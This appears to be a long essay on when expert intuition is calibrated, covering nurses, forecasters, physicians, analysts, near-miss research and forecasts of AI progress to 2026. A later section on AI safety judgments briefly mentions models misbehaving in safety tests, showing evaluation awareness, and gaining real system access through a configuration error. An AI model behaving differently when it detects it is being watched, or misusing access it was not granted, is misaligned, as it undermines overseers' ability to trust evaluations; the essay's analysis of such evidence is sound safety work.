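Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, studied how nurses spot necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease that kills 20% to 40% of the infants who develop it. Managers had nominated 14 of the 19 nurses as experts, and the other five had worked in neonatal intensive care for one to three years. Militello asked them first for a case in which they had correctly suspected the disease, and then for one in which they had wrongly suspected it and one they had missed. The early signs, such as a slightly swollen belly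 or a change in color, are hard to interpret because most infants in intensive care show some of them at some point. Experienced nurses checked the infant's chart for a harmless explanation, and knew which combinations of signs to expect next if the disease was developing.

Between 1% and 7.7% of infants in intensive care get this disease, so false alarms matter. Suppose that 5 infants in 100 develop it, and a nurse suspects it in 4 of them and in 20 of the other 95. The nurse has caught 80% of the cases, but 20 of the 24 suspicions were wrong. A second nurse catches the same 4 cases with only 2 false alarms. Both nurses can describe a correct suspicion, a false alarm and a missed case to an interviewer, and their interviews may sound similar. The first nurse might still be doing a good job, since a false alarm may lead only to a doctor's visit and some missed feeds.

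Militello was surprised to find few differences between the experts and the newer nurses. She suggests that two years may be long enough to learn the strategies. That is plausible, but the study had only five newer nurses, and two people can describe the same strategy yet differ in how well they carry it out.

Managers had identified the nurses as experts, and researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts this way. The standard has some merit. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters who say that a blaze would have spread less under a different captain. Such colleagues have watched many fires and have some idea of who handles them well. But a captain's confidence may also sway them, and Larrick and Feiler report only a modest correlation between people's claims to expertise and their later performance.

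### Weather forecasters

To measure accuracy, researchers have to record judgments before anyone knows the outcome, then compare them with what happened. Weather forecasters are ideal for this because the US National Weather Service has issued rain probabilities to the public since 1965, and forecasters soon find out whether it rained.

In the early 1970s, the service still forecast temperatures as a single number or a range, without saying how likely the range was to be right. Murphy and Winkler (1975), in *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting*, asked nine experienced forecasters in Denver and Milwaukee to add probabilities. Five first named a temperature that the next high or low was equally likely to be above or below. They then divided each half into two equally likely parts, and divided the outer parts again. This gave a range that should contain the actual temperature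 half the time, and a wider one that should contain it three-quarters of the time.

| Range | Should contain the temperature | Denver | Milwaukee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 50% of the time | 45.5% | 53.9% |
| Wide | 75% of the time | 73.5% | 79.4% |

These results are very good. The Denver forecasters were slightly overconfident and the Milwaukee forecasters slightly underconfident.

The forecasters could have been well calibrated using only old weather records, if they had made their ranges wide enough. But their forecasts were much more accurate than the records alone would have allowed. The midpoints of the Denver forecasts missed the actual temperature by an average of 3.8°F, whereas predicting the typical temperature for the month would have missed by about 9°F.

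The task was also partly new to the forecasters. They had five or six years' practice at giving probabilities, mostly for rain, and they made the temperature forecasts with only some initial instruction from the researchers. Their skill with probabilities seems to have carried over. Skills often don't, but these two tasks were similar, since both involve the same atmosphere and much of the same information. Kahneman and Klein note that forecasters are less successful with hail than with ordinary rain and temperature, so weather forecasting is another case of fractionated expertise.

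Five forecasters are a small sample, but other studies had similar results. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) reported reliable forecasts from both experiments and everyday operations in the United States. A 1981 review of calibration research, whose abstract appears in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), also found that weather forecasters, who typically had years of experience in assessing probabilities, were quite well calibrated. Brier's forecasters in 1950 were much less well calibrated. Years of giving probabilities and seeing the results may explain the improvement, although forecasting methods also improved.

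Weather forecasters don't rely on intuition alone either. Local forecasters could read a computed forecast, the national guidance, before making their own. *National Weather Service public forecast verification summary, April 1973 to March 1978* (1981) reports that they improved on this guidance, but that their advantage generally shrank over those five years. Weather forecasters therefore succeeded with the help of good tools as well as good feedback.

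### Physicians

Physicians have plenty of practice and valid cues, but they can still be badly calibrated. In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, first published in 1981, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009) asked physicians at an outpatient clinic to estimate the chance that patients with a cough had pneumonia, and compared the estimates for about 1,500 patients with chest X-rays. When the physicians were most confident, putting the chance at close to 90%, fewer than 20% of the patients had pneumonia.

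The physicians still had some skill. They gave sensible weight to the presence or absence of each symptom as evidence about pneumonia, and they seemed to take account of how common the disease was. Like Brier's forecasters, they could distinguish more likely cases from less likely ones but gave probabilities that were far too high.

One possible reason is that the physicians were thinking about what to do as well as what was true. Missing a case of pneumonia is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, so a physician who is worried about missing a case may start to call pneumonia likely.

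There is no need to inflate the probability to be careful. Suppose that missing a case is nine times as bad as taking an unnecessary X-ray, and that the chance of pneumonia is p. An X-ray is worth ordering when

9p > 1 − p

which is whenever p is above 10%. A physician who thinks the chance is 15% should order the X-ray, and has no reason to call it 60%. If missing a case were only three times as bad, the cutoff would be 25%, and the same patient would go home without one.

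Most physicians do seem to use a cutoff of this kind. Christensen-Szalanski reports in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* that they tended to act as though a patient had pneumonia when the probability was above a certain level, and as though the patient didn't when it was below. But their cutoffs were quite different. Two physicians could agree on the probability that a patient had pneumonia and still treat the patient differently, because they disagreed about which mistake was worse. So someone who sees only the decision can't tell whether the physician thought the risk was high or was less willing to accept it.

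Poor feedback may also be part of the problem. In ordinary practice, physicians tend to X-ray the patients they already suspect are ill, and many of the others get better or go elsewhere. Physicians therefore get far less feedback than weather forecasters, who can check every forecast against the weather that followed.

### Political experts

Over about two decades, Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who made a living commenting or advising on political and economic trends. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). A typical question had three possible answers, such as increase, decrease or stay about the same, and the experts gave a probability for each. Events they called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and events they called certain failed to happen about a quarter of the time.

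How bad this looks depends on the scoring rule. If the experts had said 15% every time they said 0%, their average Brier score on those forecasts would have improved only from 0.15 to about 0.13, but their logarithmic score would have improved from minus infinity to about −0.42. The 15% figure comes from Tetlock's questions, which mostly concerned fairly ordinary changes. It would probably be much lower for events that hardly ever happen, so it shouldn't be used as a general correction for anything experts call impossible.

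Kahneman and Klein's comparison of these experts with untrained newspaper readers is a little harsh. Tetlock's specialists did about as well as experts from other fields forecasting outside their own subject, and both did better than a group of undergraduates. Some knowledge of politics therefore helped, but a lifetime of study added little to what a well-informed outsider knew. The worst forecasters were people who explained most of the world with one big idea, especially when they made long-range forecasts about their own specialty.

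Simple extrapolations from past data beat the experts, which is a familiar result. In 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human predictions, mostly by clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case. Grove and colleagues (2000) later compared the two in 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63, clinicians in 8, and there was no real difference in 65. Kahneman and Klein don't think this shows that the clinicians were incompetent, because the tasks were generally noisy or complex and the formulas were often wrong too. In another study, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from a personality test, and a formula that copied a clinician's own way of weighting the scores was almost always more accurate than that clinician, which shows how much consistency alone can matter. Collins,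 in *Expertise*, adds that many of the experts who lost to formulas had poor feedback, such as recruiters who typically don't see how their choices perform. Grove and colleagues left out weather forecasting, so their results don't show how formulas compare with people who have good cues and quick feedback.

### Good forecasts despite slow feedback

Intelligence analysts can make good judgments despite slow feedback, although Shanteau thought they did badly. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found very good calibration and discrimination. The calibration errors were mainly due to underconfidence, as the analysts gave more cautious probabilities than their ability to tell what would happen from what wouldn't justified.

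The analysts could have been well calibrated just by repeating the base rate, but their discrimination required cues that predict outcomes. So at least some political questions have valid cues, and the problem with Tetlock's experts can't be that politics as a whole is unpredictable.

These forecasts may not count against the theory, because they weren't intuitions in Kahneman and Klein's sense. Analysts write reports and have time to gather evidence, give reasons and hear objections from colleagues. They can also use knowledge that they could never have learned from their own feedback. This is probably a large part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because Tetlock's experts were also free to think before they answered, and explicit reasoning didn't make their forecasts accurate.

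The analysts' questions may also have been easier than those Tetlock gave his experts. Intelligence analysts have some say over which forecasts go into a report and can leave out the ones they have no idea about. Mandel and Barnes did find better discrimination on easier forecasts, so easy questions may explain some of the analysts' accuracy. They don't explain the analysts' underconfidence, because people are usually most overconfident on hard questions, whereas these analysts were even more underconfident on hard questions than on easy ones.

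Accountability might improve experts' forecasts. A commentator who makes a bold prediction may get more attention for it and rarely suffers for being wrong. An intelligence analyst has to satisfy superiors and policymakers, some of them skeptical, and may remember an embarrassing mistake for years. Mandel and Barnes found more underconfidence on forecasts that were important for policy, which is what we would expect if analysts were protecting themselves against serious errors. Laboratory research also offers some support. Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, concluded that people think more carefully and self-critically when they expect to justify themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. When they know the audience's views, they tend to move toward them. An organization known to want a particular answer could therefore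 make its experts' judgment worse by holding them accountable.

Tetlock's experts and the Canadian analysts differed in all of these ways at once, so comparing them can't separate these explanations. To do that, researchers would have to give similar analysts the same questions and vary only whether they wrote out their reasons or had to defend them. Experience may also have played a role. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, perhaps because they had learned something despite the slow feedback, or perhaps because better analysts were more likely to stay and be promoted.

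Tetlock's later work found that specialists beat generalists at forecasting which countries would have nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting where national borders would lie. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), which he wrote with colleagues, looks back at forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about how these two slow-changing variables would look 5, 10 and 25 years later.

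Nobody can get much practice at 25-year forecasts, so the nuclear specialists' advantage can't have come from repeated feedback on that task. It more likely came from knowledge of causes. A country usually needs years to build a bomb, and a specialist may know which governments have the facilities and the motive. Border changes may depend more on sudden crises, such as the collapse of a government, where knowing the region helps less.

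The specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons is encouraging, but so few countries acquire these weapons that one or two events can change the result. Tetlock and his colleagues tested this by asking how the forecasters would have scored if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, and it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

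These results count against the idea that long-range political forecasting is always a zero-validity task. They are weaker evidence against the claim that *intuition* needs practice and feedback, because both the analysts and the nuclear specialists could have reached correct forecasts without relying on intuition. However, Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) describes well-calibrated thinkers as rare, and its examples of success are superforecasters, bridge players and weather forecasters.

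The table compares these professions on the five conditions from the checklist. The ratings on each condition are judgments based on how people do the work, and the last column gives measured results. Weather forecasters meet every condition and have excellent calibration, while political experts fail most of them and have poor calibration. The Canadian analysts are the main exception to this pattern. Fire commanders and neonatal nurses seem to meet most of the conditions, but the studies that made them famous didn't measure their calibration.

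| Profession and task | Regular cues | Practice | Fast feedback | Clear feedback | Representative outcomes | Measured calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire commanders: choosing tactics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly | None |
| Neonatal nurses: noticing early illness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | None |
| Weather forecasters: temperature | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Excellent: 50% ranges were right 45.5% and 53.9% of the time |
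| Physicians: pneumonia | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Poor: near 90% confidence, under 20% had it |
| Political experts: long-range events | Weak | Little | No | Sometimes | Unclear | Poor: "impossible" events happened about 15% of the time |
| Canadian intelligence analysts: political events | Some | Yes | No | Sometimes | Unclear | Very good, but underconfident |

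## Experiments on learning from incomplete feedback

People can judge thousands of cases and become more confident in their judgment without getting any better at it, as physicians can when they X-ray only the patients they already suspect are ill. Psychologists have identified several ways this can happen and tested some of them in experiments.

### Seeing only the cases you approved

In 1978, Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth published a model of how people become confident in judgments that have little or no validity. Part of their explanation is that people act on their judgments, and those actions determine which outcomes they see.

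Suppose an assessor at an AI company reviews 100 proposed releases and has to approve 50. Of the 100, 98 would be harmless if released and two would do serious harm. An assessor with no skill, who approves 50 at random, will approve about 49 harmless releases and one harmful one, which looks like 98% accuracy. About 49 of the 50 rejected releases would have been harmless too, but nobody finds that out because they are never released.

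| Assessor | Approvals that proved harmless (visible) | Rejections that prevented harm (invisible) |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 50 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| No skill, on average | 49 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Worst possible | 48 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The visible success rate rises only from 96% with the worst possible judgment to 100% with the best, and luck can easily hide a difference that small. About a quarter of assessors who choose at random will reject both harmful releases by chance and finish with a perfect visible record. Yet the typical random chooser gets only 50 of all 100 decisions right.

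An assessor could correct for this by asking how many of the releases would have been harmless anyway. People seldom think this way, and Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, suggest one reason. In experiments with simulated opinion polls, people remembered how many times something had happened rather than its share of the total. Working out the share also requires tracking the times it didn't happen, which takes more attention and memory. The assessor is therefore likely to remember 49 successes, which feels like a lot of evidence. Einhorn and Hogarth add that people rarely look for evidence against their own beliefs, and that most attempts to change this habit had failed. Raising the stakes in experiments through larger payoffs did not necessarily reduce extreme overconfidence either.

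The direct remedy is to accept a few randomly chosen cases that would otherwise be rejected and observe the outcomes. A bank can afford to do this with small loans, but nobody would want to do it with a release that might cause serious harm.

### Warnings that people heed

The typhoid physician made his own predictions come true, but a warning can lead people to prevent the event that would have shown it was right.

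A hypothetical engineer warns that a dam will probably fail in the next flood. Before the flood, the warning has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, the dam has an 80% chance of failing without repairs and a 4% chance with them. If it is wrong, the dam will hold with or without repairs. If the dam survives the flood, how likely is it that the warning was right?

Without repairs: (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

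With repairs: (0.5 × 0.96) / (0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5) ≈ 49%

The owners have learned a lot about whether the warning was right if they ignored it, but almost nothing if they heeded it. In the latter case, the engineer may still count the intact dam as a success, and the owners may still feel that they wasted their money. An article from AIHA, an association of workplace health and safety specialists, compares the owners' reaction to noticing that we snap our fingers to keep elephants away when there aren't any elephants.

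This also makes it harder to judge the people who give warnings. If managers act on the convincing warnings and ignore the weak ones, the warnings that get a clear test are mostly weak. Someone who gives both kinds will then seem to be wrong more often than they are.

People who act on a false alarm don't always ignore the next warning. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of two hurricanes in 1996. People in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in their decisions about whether to leave.

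### Rare events

Even someone who sees every outcome can misjudge a risk if the important outcome is rare. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening on each of 50 independent occasions. The chance of never seeing it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. There is a 31% chance of seeing it once, which suggests a 2% risk, and a 9% chance of seeing it at least twice, which suggests a risk of 4% or more. Most people who relied on the observed rate would therefore underestimate the risk, and the rest would overestimate it, even though the observed rates average 1% across many observers.

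Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, tested what people do with samples like these. They gave 100 students in Israel choices between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The other half saw two buttons, one for each gamble, and each click showed one outcome drawn from that gamble. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money. Each student faced three of the six pairs, so 25 students in each group chose between each pair.

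One problem resembles deciding whether to pay for a precaution. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, because it loses 3.2 points on average. Of the students who read the odds, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who learned by clicking.

The two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points across the six problems. In every problem, the difference was in the direction we would expect if people who learn from experience give rare outcomes too little weight. Doing so sometimes helped them. In another problem, an 80% chance of 4 points was better on average than a certain 3 points, and 88% of the clicking group chose it, compared with 36% of the reading group. Ignoring the occasional bad outcome worked well there because it wasn't very bad.

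A large part of the explanation is that the students didn't click much. The median was 15 clicks per problem, spread over both buttons, and 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. This affected their choices. In the problem with the large loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. Recent clicks also had more influence, with the second half of a student's sample predicting 75% of final choices and the first half 59%. A rare outcome is unlikely to appear among the last few clicks, so it would lose influence even in a large sample.

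Researchers disagree about how much of the effect is psychological. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that it mostly comes from sampling error, since people can't give proper weight to something they haven't seen. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error does not fully explain the effect. A 2018 meta-analysis of more than 70,000 choices by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap between experience and description, but that some of the gap remained when sampling error was almost eliminated. The disagreement matters in practice because, if sampling error is the only problem, showing people a larger and fairer set of cases should fix it.

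People can also give rare events too much weight. They tend to do this when they read about a rare outcome along with its probability, and the influence of recent events implies that they may also do it when a rare event has just happened, at least for a while. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. Parents can read this figure, while few doctors have seen a patient have a seizure after the vaccine. Parents and doctors may therefore disagree about whether to vaccinate even though neither has the facts wrong.

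### Near misses

A near miss is an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but by luck did not. Near misses should be valuable because people can learn about disasters from them without suffering one. Suppose a spacecraft is lost only if two independent safeguards both fail. In 20 missions no spacecraft is lost, but the first safeguard fails 10 times. If the second safeguard fails a tenth of the time, each mission has about a 5% chance of disaster. Twenty missions without a loss are not surprising at that level of risk, so someone who counts only lost spacecraft could miss a serious problem that they would see by counting the first safeguard's failures.

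People often count only disasters as failures. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. Each participant read a version in which the manager's decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Ratings were similar after a near miss and a success, but significantly different after a failure. Luck made the difference between the near miss and the failure, so participants were mostly rating the manager's luck.

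In further experiments, participants managed a simulated vehicle day by day and could consult estimates of damage to its wheels. In one of these experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data on failures and gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. People with near-miss information made riskier choices.

Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people took more risk after a near miss because they felt less at risk, not necessarily because they thought failure had become less probable. A sensible person might lower their estimate after a near miss, since surviving a danger can be some evidence that it is smaller than they thought, but Dillon and Tinsley found that this explanation didn't fit well. If so, checking a person's calibration would not reveal the problem, because their stated probabilities could be well calibrated while their decisions became more reckless.

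Near misses affect specialists in risk too. Newswise describes a 2011 study by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin, who recruited members of the public and experts in risk analysis and natural disasters. In both groups, people who had narrowly missed being flooded chose less flood insurance than people who hadn't, and some chose none. Those who had escaped a hurricane by chance were also less willing to evacuate for the next one.

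The effect depends on how people interpret the event. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes the same three researchers' finding that people underestimate later dangers when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Dillon calls this a resilient near miss, because the system seems to have coped. People who see the event as a disaster that *almost happened*, a vulnerable near miss, are more likely to take precautions.

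Visible harm encourages the second interpretation. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) told some participants about an earlier hurricane near miss with no bad consequences, others about one with obvious harm, and others about none. Those who heard about the harmless near miss were the least likely to protect themselves. Hearing about it made them more optimistic in general but did not change their taste for risk. This is a problem for safety managers, because a warning may be easiest to ignore when no one was hurt.

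### How far the experiments apply to professionals

Most participants in the rare-event experiments had little in common with an experienced professional. They were students playing for small sums, and the worst outcome cost them 64 cents. Hertwig and colleagues also counted anything with a probability of 20% or less as rare, which they admit was somewhat arbitrary. A professional who worries about a one-in-a-thousand accident can look up past cases, talk to colleagues and build a model. Experience also has advantages. Hertwig and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors properly used base rates they had learned from their own patients, but not base rates given to them as numbers.

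The near-miss experiments are more relevant because some participants were NASA staff or risk experts. But the participants responded to descriptions of imaginary situations, and people may behave differently when their own house or job is at stake. Evidence from real events is mixed. The people who evacuated for Hurricane Bertha don't seem to have become much more complacent, but households in flood-prone parts of Florida reported less worry about flooding after Hurricane Dorian missed the state in 2019.

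Organizations also seem able to learn from near misses, though not from all of them. Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied airlines, which already collect a lot of data on them. According to Newswise, Madsen thinks airlines may be overlooking near misses they consider benign. He recommends paying attention to events the industry once found unacceptable but now treats as normal because they happen often.

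NASA had this problem with the space shuttle. Foam debris had struck the shuttle on at least seven launches before it fatally damaged Columbia, according to Design World. The article also reports Madsen's finding that NASA was better at recording and using near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. The study, *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, treats these signals as something organizations can change.

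AIHA, an association of safety professionals, claims that they are nearly alone in routinely seeing near misses as warnings before anything bad happens. AIHA may be biased in their favor, and the risk experts in the 2011 study did no better than the public. But the claim and the finding could both be true, because someone who knows a lot about risk may have had little practice investigating near misses. That would be another case of fractionated expertise.

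The experiments are good evidence that these mechanisms exist and of the direction in which they push people, but not of how strongly they affect a given profession. Estimating that requires data on the profession's own judgments and outcomes.

### How the same mechanisms could affect AI safety judgments

A company that withholds an AI model does not learn what would have happened if it had released it. It can still get some evidence by giving the model to a few vetted users, or from a comparable model that a rival may soon release. If the rival's model does no harm, that is some evidence that the company was too cautious, although the two models may differ in whatever made the first one dangerous. Feedback on released models is also incomplete, because a criminal who got useful help from a model has no reason to report it. Staff could therefore become overconfident in their decisions to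 withhold models as well as in their decisions to release them.

Suppose staff warn that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company blocks such requests, and a year passes without an attack. As with the repaired dam, the quiet year is weak evidence about whether the danger was real, though staff may feel vindicated and managers may conclude that the danger was imaginary. The company would learn more by testing the model under controlled conditions with the safeguard switched off, because this shows what the model could do without it.

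Research on rare events suggests one reason why people who use AI all day might disagree with people who mostly read about its dangers. Thousands of uneventful sessions with a model may give an engineer false reassurance, while someone who has just read a vivid scenario with a small probability attached may give that scenario too much weight. The experimenters could tell who was mistaken because they knew the true odds, but nobody knows the true odds of an AI catastrophe. Researchers whose job is to provoke bad behavior from AI also work closely with it, but they see far more bad behavior than ordinary users do and may overestimate how common it is unless they allow for this.

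When a safety test catches a model doing something dangerous, staff can see this as proof that testing works or as a disaster that almost happened. Dillon defines a near miss as an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster and avoided it partly by luck. If a model misbehaves in a contrived scenario where it has no access to anything real, no disaster was close, and treating the result as a near miss is a false alarm. The behavior may still be a useful sign of what the model would do elsewhere. If a model gains access to real systems through a configuration error and happens to do no damage, that is a near miss, and treating it as a success is false reassurance. Madsen's advice about events that have come to seem normal could apply to evaluation awareness, now that it appears in so many of the transcripts companies use to judge their models. Anthropic's August risk report cites experience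 with earlier models, which is more reassuring if those models' aims and safeguards kept them out of trouble than if they never encountered circumstances in which they would have caused it.

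## Forecasts of AI progress and how they fared

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are easier to check than forecasts of its effects on the world. If someone predicts that a model will score 60% on a math test by December, anyone can check the score in December. People have made thousands of such predictions since 2021, so there is now a record of how well experts and others understand the pace of AI progress.

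Older predictions were mostly dates for human-level AI. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 of them in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. The most common prediction, from experts and non-experts alike, was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away. The experts' dates contradicted one another and closely resembled older predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala argued that we should expect this, partly because predicting such dates has many of the features that Shanteau found in tasks where experts do poorly. For example, forecasters may wait decades for feedback on their predictions.

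### The 2022 tournament

The best-documented test of shorter-range forecasts is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI and other threats. They answered 172 questions, and the organizers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the outcomes for the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

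Four of the results concerned AI. Three were scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

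| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, both far worse than a forecast of 50% would have scored. The experts' advantage looks larger under logarithmic scoring, with about −3.8 for the superforecasters and −2.5 for the experts.

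The four results the superforecasters gave probabilities for all depended on how fast companies improved their language models, so anyone who misjudged that would probably get all four wrong. Multiplying the four probabilities together, which gives 1 in 32,000, overstates how surprising the results were because it treats them as unrelated. The results are good evidence that these forecasters underestimated AI progress between 2022 and 2025, but much weaker evidence than four unrelated failures would be.

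Although the forecasters underestimated AI progress, they overestimated progress in two climate technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Superforecasters' estimates of how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air were too high by a factor of 32, and experts' estimates by a factor of 60. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both subjects, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI experts' better results may therefore be partly due to specialists' optimism about the technology they study, as well as their knowledge of it.

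Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the participants. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

Individual forecasters still failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This is less bad than it sounds, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Predicting no change does well on such questions, but it would have failed badly on the Olympiad.

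Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual's forecast. The medians did slightly better than the no-change algorithm, though the evidence for this was weak, and they did not beat trend extrapolation. Medians help because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. If nearly everyone expects AI to improve too slowly, the median forecast will be too slow as well.

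The correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. The organizers had hoped that accuracy would show whose risk estimates to trust, since the experts gave a much higher probability of human extinction than the superforecasters did. So the tournament doesn't support the idea that people who worry about AI are bad forecasters, or that better forecasters worry more.

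A small correlation between forecasting skill and views on risk could still exist. Suppose the true correlation is 0.2, but only 30% of the variation in people's scores reflects skill and the rest is luck. We would then expect an observed correlation of about 0.2 × √0.3 = 0.11, which could easily go undetected in a study of 169 people. More questions will resolve in 2030, and these may separate skill from luck better.

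### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters had also underestimated AI progress before the tournament. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest in which the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked professional superforecasters to predict AI scores on MATH and MMLU, and they greatly underestimated both. In a follow-up contest for 2023, forecasters underestimated progress again, and experts did so by even more. But experts beat superforecasters on AI in the tournament, so it isn't clear which group is better in general.

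Forecasts for 2025 were much closer. In a survey run by AI Digest, 421 people predicted the best scores that AI would achieve by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports these results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
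| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard math problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the medians were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. This might mean people had learned from earlier surprises. But the forecasts were only for a year ahead, and the survey's participants were unusually interested in AI. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. People who expected those machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately as people who expected them later.

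The same forecasters were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They thought 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", which it did. The rating is OpenAI's judgment of its own models, so we can't infer from it how dangerous the models were.

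The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. One of its questions uses the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, which evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. In a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, the median expert predicted that the best 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed.

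In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several of the panel's forecasts with what happened. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The panel's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. But Todd credits most forecasters with correctly expecting no large effects on employment or GDP by now.

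Todd identified two reasons why the forecasts underestimated progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd had guessed that it would slow about halfway back to the older trend. Todd also hadn't fully understood that a rise from 2% to 4% on these benchmarks could represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd reports correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately afterwards. This is one person's account of their own learning, but it is the kind of improvement we hope to see when feedback is fast and clear.

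Trends helped less in predicting when AI would do something for the first time. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof by AI agents that solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd, who knew how quickly benchmark scores were rising, had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because of an expected gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

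### A written test and a laboratory

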